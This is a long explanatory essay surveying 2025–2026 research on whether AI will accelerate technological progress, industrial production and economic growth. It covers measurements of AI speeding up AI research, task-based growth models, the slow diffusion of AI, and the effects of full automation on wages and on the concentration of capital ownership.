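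Their conservative scenario supplies ten million times the effort, which they calculate would yield more than 300 years of progress at today's rate. That is ten thousand times more effort than necessary, but it produces only about three times as much progress. The conclusion is therefore robust to large errors in the forecasts of AI growth, though much less robust to an error in the equation.

### When experiments set the pace

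The equation includes only the thinking part of research, which also needs laboratories, materials and people or robots to handle them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give cognitive effort a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, based on the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If the physical inputs do not grow, cognitive effort has to jump about 80-fold at first instead of 21.5-fold, and then grow by 57 per cent a year instead of 40. To allow for these complications, they raise the requirement from 1,000 to 10,000, which is still far below ten million.

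However, their formula lets extra thinking make up for missing equipment without limit. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, to one. With a value of 0.5 and the same weights, even infinite cognitive effort could raise total research effort only 3.3-fold if laboratories stayed the same. Technology would then advance about two and a half times as fast as now, rather than ten times. The disagreement depends less on how many AI researchers there will be than on how much they can do without more equipment.

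Time is another constraint. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years cannot finish sooner, however well AI designs it. If the design of a second such trial depends on the results of the first, the two take ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try an equation in which experiments must increasingly be run in sequence, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth to just under 20 per cent a year, but only if ideas do not get harder to find. They concede that their case is no longer clear under those assumptions.

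Their main reply is that scarce experiments would become far more productive. Researchers with almost unlimited cognitive labour could plan each experiment in great detail, reanalyse old data, and replace some physical tests with simulations. They could also move human workers into running experiments, and later automate that work with robots. These gains are plausible, but a simulation is only as accurate as the knowledge used to build it, and in poorly understood fields that knowledge has to come from experiments.

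MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that progress could be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology might advance so far that progress averaged across all fields amounted to a century's worth, even if medicine and particle physics stood still. Recent results fit that pattern. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems have constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. None of this work required a laboratory. In medicine, they cite AI systems that propose new uses for existing drugs, but researchers still have to test those proposals on patients.

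Uneven progress would differ from the compressed century in the thought experiment, however. The years from 1925 to 2025 brought penicillin, jet aircraft and high-yield crops as well as computers. A decade with a hundred years of progress in mathematics and ten in medicine could still be transformative, but it would change daily life in other ways and leave many material problems unsolved.

Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend rapid growth into an S-shaped curve eventually, but say that nobody knows when. Some of the frictions they discuss arise within AI development:

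- Each further gain in ability may require many times more compute than the last.
- Developers may run out of good training data, although systems may be able to generate more through simulation and practice.
- More capable models may need so much compute that running them stays expensive.
- Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity may use up much of the new capacity against each other.
- Tasks that still require people may hold back everything that depends on them.

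They think progress could either reach the limits of current methods by the end of the decade or continue until then without major obstacles. Their compute forecasts leave out robotics and legal constraints, which both matter a great deal for turning research into physical products.

### From laboratories to factories

If AI could also expand physical production, equipment shortages would hold research back less. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to lead to an *industrial explosion*, a rapid and sustained increase in how fast industry grows. Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually lacks the workers to run them. With capable AI and dexterous robots, automated factories could produce the robots, chips and power plants needed for more factories.

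In one example, automated factories could double their number in two years if they made nothing else. Three-quarters of them build new factories while the rest make other goods, so the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles in about two and a half. Robots would also get cheaper as more were made. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of total capacity. If robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold rise in cumulative production would cut their cost by about 97.5 per cent.

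MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that people would have to help build the first capable robots, so the expansion would start gradually. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but said it was improving rapidly.

Regulation could slow industrial growth more than the example suggests. The two-year figure is based on the one to three years it takes to build a power plant or an advanced factory, and explicitly excludes permit delays. If each round of construction needed three more years for permits, the stock of factories would take over six years to double, allowing fewer than two doublings in a decade.

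MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that only a few countries need to loosen their rules, because the advantages of faster growth would be obvious to the rest. Dafoe sees the same competitive pressure in the history of technology. That pressure is a good reason to doubt that strict rules in one country would stop an industrial explosion, but a permissive country would still need minerals, machine tools and chips, some of which come from countries with stricter rules. Faster industry would also raise national output only as far as other parts of the economy could keep up.

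### Measurements from autumn 2026

AI companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own research. These figures cover only AI research, which is an unusually favourable case because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments on computers. They also come from a period when people still direct the work, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast concerns the decade after parity.

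The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was an index combining a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests of ability).

Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may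 be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

The index shows a faster pace but not what caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. On a simple reading, AI would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Lorica adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

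METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

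OpenAI took a different approach in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), and estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. The results appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
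| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models for users. These are rapid gains, but AI systems can perform much better on benchmarks than on real work. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in early 2025 that the best systems matched experts on machine-learning test problems with time limits of up to about four hours. More than a year and a half later, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of real tasks of similar length on their own.

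A higher completion rate also doesn't translate directly into faster research. If half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, and AI cannot speed up that half, even instant coding can at most double the researcher's output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that faster coding has a limited effect on overall progress, though some colleagues disagree. In its earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI expected bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than the growth in code and experiments, and said that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. AI labour can also be expensive, with some AI researchers using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

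## How automation changes economic growth

Faster research raises national output only if the rest of the economy can use the results. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without visibly changing the long-run rate. As the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Perhaps these inventions only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same for a while longer.

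Economists who expect AI to break this pattern often use the same kind of model as those who expect the pattern to continue. The two groups disagree mainly about how soon machines will do the last tasks that still need people.

### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat everything an economy produces as the result of many tasks. Total output is

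Y = Z × (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is the task's weight, Z is general productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Either people or machines can do each task:

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢ Kᵢ + ψₗᵢ Lᵢ

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that firms devote to the task, and each ψ is how much of the task one unit of capital or labour completes. Firms use whichever is cheaper. A task becomes automated when they switch from people to machines.

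Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below one. This makes every task essential, because more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. A task whose output grows slowly then becomes a bottleneck, or "weak link", for the whole economy.

The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. Leaving out Z, the formula becomes 1/Y = Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ, and the terms add up like the stages of a journey, where even an instant flight would leave the time spent on the ground. For a group of tasks that earns a share s of national income, the calculation runs as follows:

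1. In a competitive market, the group's share of income equals its share of the sum on the right-hand side.
2. If the group's output becomes unlimited, its part of the sum falls to zero.
3. The rest of the sum is (1 − s)/Y, so total output rises from Y to Y/(1 − s).

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would multiply output by only 1.02. Unlimited output of tasks that earn half of all income would double it, and a 90 per cent share would multiply it by ten. For other values of σ, the multiple is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)):

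| Share of income earned by the tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all labour income) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ, the elasticity of substitution, and take cognitive work to be a third of the economy, so automating all of it perfectly would raise output by less than a fifth. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), cognitive work is half of all inputs in the journal version of Jones's essay, and automating it raises output by 19 per cent. These figures imply a σ of 0.2.

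These figures apply if the displaced workers stay idle. Suppose instead that cognitive work, other work and capital each earn a third of national income, and every cognitive worker moves into other work and does it equally well. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by 48 per cent instead of 19 per cent, and with σ at 0.5 it would double. New investment would add more. The table therefore understates what the economy could gain once it had time to adjust, though the gain would still be finite.

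The evidence for a low σ is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital as a whole and labour. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because the broader estimates also include the effect of switching tasks from people to machines. Income from computers also suggests a low σ. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent of the economy during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown.

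### What automation has added since 1950

In this model, long-run growth comes mostly from automating more and more tasks. Firms automate a task when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

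Official data do not show which tasks firms have automated or when, so for this estimate they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms had automated nothing new after 1950. Growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, would have been 87 per cent lower. Machines would have become much better at the tasks they already did, but the tasks people still did would have limited output.

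That figure depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had declined. If firms automated at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The estimates have also changed between drafts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at around half. The exercise also assumes that inventors would have improved the same machines just as fast even with no new tasks to use them on.

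### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. The better machines take over more tasks and raise output, so research spending rises too. One simulation continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, 9.5 points a year faster than people. The March 2026 draft gives these results:

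| | Past pattern continues | Whole economy resembles the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In slides for a talk in May, Jones raised growth in the fast simulation to 13 per cent by 2040 and barely changed the slow one. The equations produce infinite income because they contain no limits on land, energy or minerals, so that result is not a literal prediction.

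Growth in the very long run depends on whether some essential tasks will always need people. Suppose machines become infinitely good at 95 per cent of tasks and people keep the rest. With σ at 0.3, output rises about 3.6-fold, and growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5 per cent, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a per cent a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow simulation, the two scenarios look identical for about 75 years, so no one could tell in advance from growth statistics which one an economy was heading for.

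There is also an intermediate case, in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Here growth explodes if the feedback between output, ideas and automation is strong enough, and a rule of thumb gives its strength:

(growth in human productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth in output

A growth explosion requires a value above one. With human productivity growing at 0.5 per cent and output at 3 per cent, the computer-industry simulation gives about 2.1. The slow simulation gives just under one, but it would reach one if the automation rate were about 1.75 per cent instead of 1.7. Even without an explosion, growth in the slow simulation eventually climbs towards 19 per cent a year, though this takes a very long time. Jones and Tonetti are therefore much more sceptical about the speed of the change than about its eventual size.

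### Models in which growth explodes

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also set σ below one but get very different results. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine would need to do them, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. If human work includes tasks of unlimited complexity, some always remain for people, and growth can continue at roughly its historical pace. But the human brain has finite computing power. If that limits how complex human tasks can be, machines can do all of them by a definite date.

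After full automation, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's industrial explosion. Doubling capital can double output, and firms can invest the proceeds in more capital. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within twenty years and within five, and growth becomes about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual case, especially with the five-year date. They took those dates from an estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the simulations are evidence about the effects of full automation but provide little evidence about when it will happen. Korinek and Suh also show that a fixed supply of something essential, such as minerals, could eventually stop growth.

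Reviewing this literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research alone might not make growth explosive, but Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that surprisingly little automation elsewhere is needed to do so. In their simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth heads towards infinity within six years. This happens because discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

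Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, made a more general argument in a 2023 review. They started from the common view among growth economists that doubling people, capital and ideas together would more than double output. Firms could add AI workers as fast as they built computers to run them, whereas economic growth does not by itself produce more people. Higher output would then pay for more AI workers, who would raise output again. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks, and concluded that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Epoch later built this kind of feedback into *GATE* (2025), an interactive model in which users can vary assumptions about AI development, investment and frictions.

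### How soon machines could do the last tasks

All these results depend on when machines will be able to do every task essential to production, including physical tasks, at a competitive cost. The elasticity of substitution (σ) determines how much an economy gains before then, but it does not guarantee that people keep any tasks. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines take over every task in the long run even with σ below one, because they keep getting better at whichever task is next to be automated.

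Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti expect automation far too late. Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include helping a dementia patient through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires, and general-purpose robots to match a typical worker at around the same time. The forecast is for growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, with remaining bottlenecks such as energy. It relies on the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete on a computer. Its weakest step is extending this trend to physical work, because robots also need hardware, which factories take time to build.

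*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticises the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks by a common formula, whereas Coey argues that firms would direct research at the most profitable bottlenecks. But firms have always had good reason to target expensive bottlenecks, and the automation rate measured since 1950 already reflects those efforts. Coey's objection that the model lacks digital workers matters more, since AI agents that could do whole jobs would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. Coey also points out that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI cannot specifically improve itself.

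In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues published a joint model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's own institute. The model makes it easier to see where the differences come from. The paper compares three scenarios for 2030, all with σ set at 0.5.

| Assumptions and results for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
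| Share of that work in which people or firms actually use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third. The same economists, using the same elasticity, get results ranging from a barely noticeable effect to more than three times the growth rate the American economy reached at the height of the dot-com boom, depending on how capable AI is, how widely people use it and how much it helps. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Even the extreme scenario is not an upper limit, because the model excludes rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation.

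Economic growth could depend as much on how widely people use AI as on what AI can do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed more because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a slow transition in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as those did.

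Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products into everyday use. Laboratory progress can be very fast without speeding up the later stages much, because different things limit those stages.

Products have to work reliably outside the laboratory. A model can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, because the job differs from answering exam questions. Much of what a job requires is also unwritten, so developers can learn it only by trying a system in real workplaces. This can take a long time. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for them.

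Caution slows the adoption of AI further where mistakes can kill people, and for good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that many American hospitals adopted. Outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases and burdened doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this lead hospitals and regulators to demand evidence, which takes years to gather. Courts and lawmakers also have to settle who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

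Organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, because belts and shafts still carried the power to every machine. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. That required new skills and often new factories, and it took about forty years. A company that gives its staff an AI assistant but keeps all its old procedures may similarly gain little.

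There are good reasons to think AI will spread faster than electricity did. It reaches users through computers and networks they already have, and it can help design the changes that organisations need to make. An agent that can do a whole job may fit into a company as a new employee would, with little reorganisation. New firms can also build everything around AI and take customers from older firms, putting those firms under the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that new firms face the same laws and the same cautious customers, and that people still have to trust an agent before they hand it a whole job. This reply is strongest for medicine, construction and government, and weaker for software and marketing, where mistakes usually do little harm and there are few rules.

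AI's eventual effect would still be large if it spread slowly. At 2 per cent a year, income per person grows almost twentyfold in 150 years. Jones, who expects weak links to delay the benefits, still thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He adds that the same weak links could also cause harm. If every part of a system is essential, an attacker who uses AI to break one, such as the payment network, can do enormous damage long before AI has made the whole system more productive.

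AI's effect on growth also depends on whether it keeps producing improvements after everyone has adopted it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. The dynamo led to a long series of other inventions, and the microscope made research more productive. If AI resembles the dynamo or the microscope, it could permanently speed up growth, even if it takes decades to spread.

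### Adoption and productivity in 2026

Nearly 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used AI by late 2024, a faster uptake than that of personal computers or the internet, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures count people who hardly use it. They cite a 2024 estimate that generative AI was helping with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

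Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues cite found 18 per cent of American firms using AI in late 2025. These firms tended to be larger and employed 32 per cent of workers, but they used AI for only some of their work. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could significantly affect about 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, and that people used it in about a tenth of the cases where it could help. On these estimates, AI had a part in roughly 1.4 per cent of all work. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what AI can do and what people use it for.

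The International Center for Law & Economics found that, in studies of writing, customer support, programming, accounting, law and translation, using AI cut the time for a task by 15 to more than 50 per cent. But large gains on 1.4 per cent of work add little to a whole economy's productivity. The formula and starting values of Korinek and colleagues imply that AI would have raised total productivity by only 0.25 to 0.4 per cent by mid-2026.

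Small effects on productivity are hard to detect in national statistics, which statistical offices revise repeatedly. The economist Alex Imas first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that these statistics did not yet show gains from AI, then changed that assessment in March 2026 after a large upward revision seemed to show them. A revision can have many causes, so this is weak evidence. Official figures may also miss some of the benefit because they measure quality improvements and time savings poorly. Economists' forecasts differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's forecast of 0.7 points.

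Small effects in 2026 are weak evidence against fast growth later. Korinek and colleagues start all three of their scenarios from the same estimates for mid-2026, and the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. By 2030, the share of work done with AI would have to roughly triple in the modest scenario and rise about twentyfold in the extreme one. People now use AI for only a tenth of what it could help with, so much of the twentyfold increase would have to come from changes in how firms work.

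## What happens to wages and ownership

How automation affects wages depends on whether people keep any essential tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, if machines became infinitely good at 95 per cent of tasks, nearly all income would go to the people doing the other 5 per cent, because only their work would still be scarce. If machines could also do the remaining tasks, that work would no longer be scarce, and most income would go to the owners of the machines.

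The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), works out what people would earn once machines can do everything.

### A model in which compute can do all work

Restrepo assumes that developers learn how to make computers do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and that the stock of compute keeps growing without limit. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. Where customers value a human touch, as in therapy, he assumes enough extra compute could make up for its absence. Some jobs might take so much compute that people remain cheaper, so firms would not automate everything they could.

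The model has two kinds of work. *Bottleneck work* must expand or become infinitely valuable for output to keep rising. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. Possible examples are crafts, hospitality, design and the work of academic economists.

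AI eventually does all the bottleneck work in this model, though people may do some of it too. Suppose AI systems produced energy and only people delivered goods. Energy would grow with compute while deliveries stayed the same, so deliveries would become more and more valuable until firms automated them as well. Comparative advantage, the principle that trading partners gain by specialising, does not protect these jobs, because a large enough partner produces both goods and sets the price of each.

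Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people. So many would be available to do it that their wages would be too low for automation to be worth the compute. Lichtenberg (2026) presents this as a forecast in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, but Restrepo calls it only a possibility.

Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, total output approaches

Y = A × (Q + Σ cₛHₛ) + N

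Q is the stock of compute and A is the output that one more unit of it produces. Hₛ is the number of people with skill s who compete with AI, and cₛ is the compute needed to replace one of them at the most demanding task they can do. N is the output of people who use their skills for supplementary work that AI doesn't do. In this formula the contributions of workers and machines are simply added together, whereas today each makes the other more productive. An economy without any people would therefore still produce A × Q.

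The formula also determines wages:

1. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of compute to do a bookkeeper's work for a year.
2. If a person does the work, those 1,000 units are free for other uses.
3. If each unit produces $40 of output elsewhere, the bookkeeper adds $40,000 to the economy.
4. An employer who offered less would lose the bookkeeper to a competitor, and nobody would pay more because compute would be cheaper. The wage is therefore $40,000.

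A tenfold rise in compute would not change that wage. Once every bottleneck is automated, ten times the compute can do ten times as much of every essential kind of work. Output from compute then rises tenfold, so each unit of compute is worth as much as before. People in supplementary jobs earn less than the cost of the compute that would replace them, since firms would otherwise automate their jobs too.

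### How the labour share can fall while wages hold steady

Suppose all human work together is worth a constant 50 units a year, and income from compute starts at 50 and grows:

| Income from work | Income from compute | Total income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 200 | 250 | 20% |
| 50 | 450 | 500 | 10% |
| 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

If compute income grew by 20 per cent a year, someone who lives on an average wage and owns no capital would go from half the average income to a twentieth of it in about 16 years. Nobody's wage would have fallen, and wages would still buy as much as before. The labour share would keep falling towards zero as long as compute grew.

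Compute is very far from dominating the economy in this way. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. By those estimates, the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion. The comparison is very rough, since a brain's processing power may be a poor guide to the compute needed to replace a worker.

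Wages stay flat in the example because technology does not improve. When Restrepo adds AI systems that do research, technology improves and makes both compute and people more productive. If compute grows by 10 per cent a year and ideas get harder to find at the rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, Restrepo's formulas imply that output grows by about 14 per cent a year and wages by about 4 per cent. The labour share still tends to zero, but wages would grow twice as fast as American incomes have over the past 150 years.

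### Why average wages could rise, and what could prevent it

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He proves this by imagining that 1 per cent of workers, with a typical mix of skills, move to a zone without AI and produce things the old way. They would produce 1 per cent of what the old economy made, equal to their old wages. The AI economy would lose output equal to their new wages, because competitive wages equal what workers contribute. If the new wages were lower than the old ones, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the new wages cannot be lower.

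This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because Restrepo's "old economy" has no computing at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, point out that the economy is already partly automated and that workers may not gain from automating the rest. In Restrepo's model, total wages can fall at times during the transition, though never below their level in an economy without computers, which could be well below today's.

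The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Suppose a farmer grows $100,000 worth of food on rented land and pays $20,000 in rent. If a data centre would pay $90,000 for the same land, the farmer must match that offer and keeps only $10,000. People could no longer return to the old way of life, because they could not afford the land for it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents combined would still rise. Workers who own no land could still be worse off, because the rents would go to landowners.

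In the model, more compute raises total wages as long as the methods of automation stay the same. If compute stopped growing early, wages would gain less, but people would keep a larger share of income. Thompson and colleagues think compute may well grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. They show that annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent around the turn of the century to 4 per cent in 2015–18. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. From 2014 to 2023, most of the improvement in language models came from spending more on compute, and developers cannot indefinitely raise their spending faster than the economy grows.

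Even if wages rise on average, people with particular skills can lose a lot. Suppose a specialist earns $100,000 because nobody knows how to automate one essential task. If a developer finds a way to do it with $30,000 worth of compute, the specialist's wage immediately falls to $30,000. If the method already exists but compute is scarce, the wage instead falls gradually as compute gets cheaper, and people have time to plan. When the change is abrupt, workers whose tasks can't yet be automated can earn large temporary premiums. Lichtenberg sees a similar premium in the American building trades, where workers on data centres earn about 32 per cent more than those on other projects.

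Wages also depend on which parts of a job firms automate. If software takes over the easy parts, fewer people can do what is left, and their pay may rise. If it takes over the expert parts, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall. A navigation app, for example, lets newcomers compete with drivers who spent years learning a city's streets. Thompson and colleagues cite historical evidence that wages fall when automation mainly affects workers' most expert tasks. They add that very rich owners might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work contributes, which would violate another of Restrepo's assumptions.

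### When income depends on ownership

If most income comes from capital, the distribution of capital matters more than the distribution of skills. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, applies this idea to the work of the economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so inequality tends to grow without limit unless taxes, wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it.

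Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated machines, each machine earned less and workers became more valuable, so the process corrected itself. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports the view that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour, at least in the United States. If robots can also operate the machines, more capital no longer raises the value of human work, and the process no longer corrects itself.

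Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

| Distribution | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public shares | Well over 0.9 |

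If all income came from capital and every kind of capital did equally well, American income would become as unequal as wealth is now. Trammell and Patel expect it to become even more unequal. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, which don't help produce chips or robots. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, have also grown from 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 per cent.

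Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 20 per cent a year on it. One reinvests 80 per cent of its income and the other reinvests 50 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 16 and 10 per cent a year. After fifty years the first family is about 14 times richer. Today, the poorer family's children might catch up by earning high wages or starting a company. In a fully automated economy, AI would do the work and start the companies, so a family that spent its capital would have almost no way to earn it back.

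Poor countries would face the same problem. Many have grown quickly by importing machines and methods that made their plentiful labour more productive. If robots can do the work anywhere, cheap labour no longer attracts investment. Natural resources would help some countries, but they earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of them.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that capital's share of income could rise without reaching 100 per cent. Capital might take 70 or 80 per cent of income and then stop growing faster than the rest of the economy. Labour's share would fall to zero only if machines could perfectly replace people in every task, or if investors kept finding it worthwhile to add capital, however much already existed. AI hardware loses value quickly as better chips appear. If it loses 30 per cent a year and savers want a real return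 of 3 per cent, a machine that cost $100 has to earn $33 a year. Shortages of land or energy could push its earnings below that.

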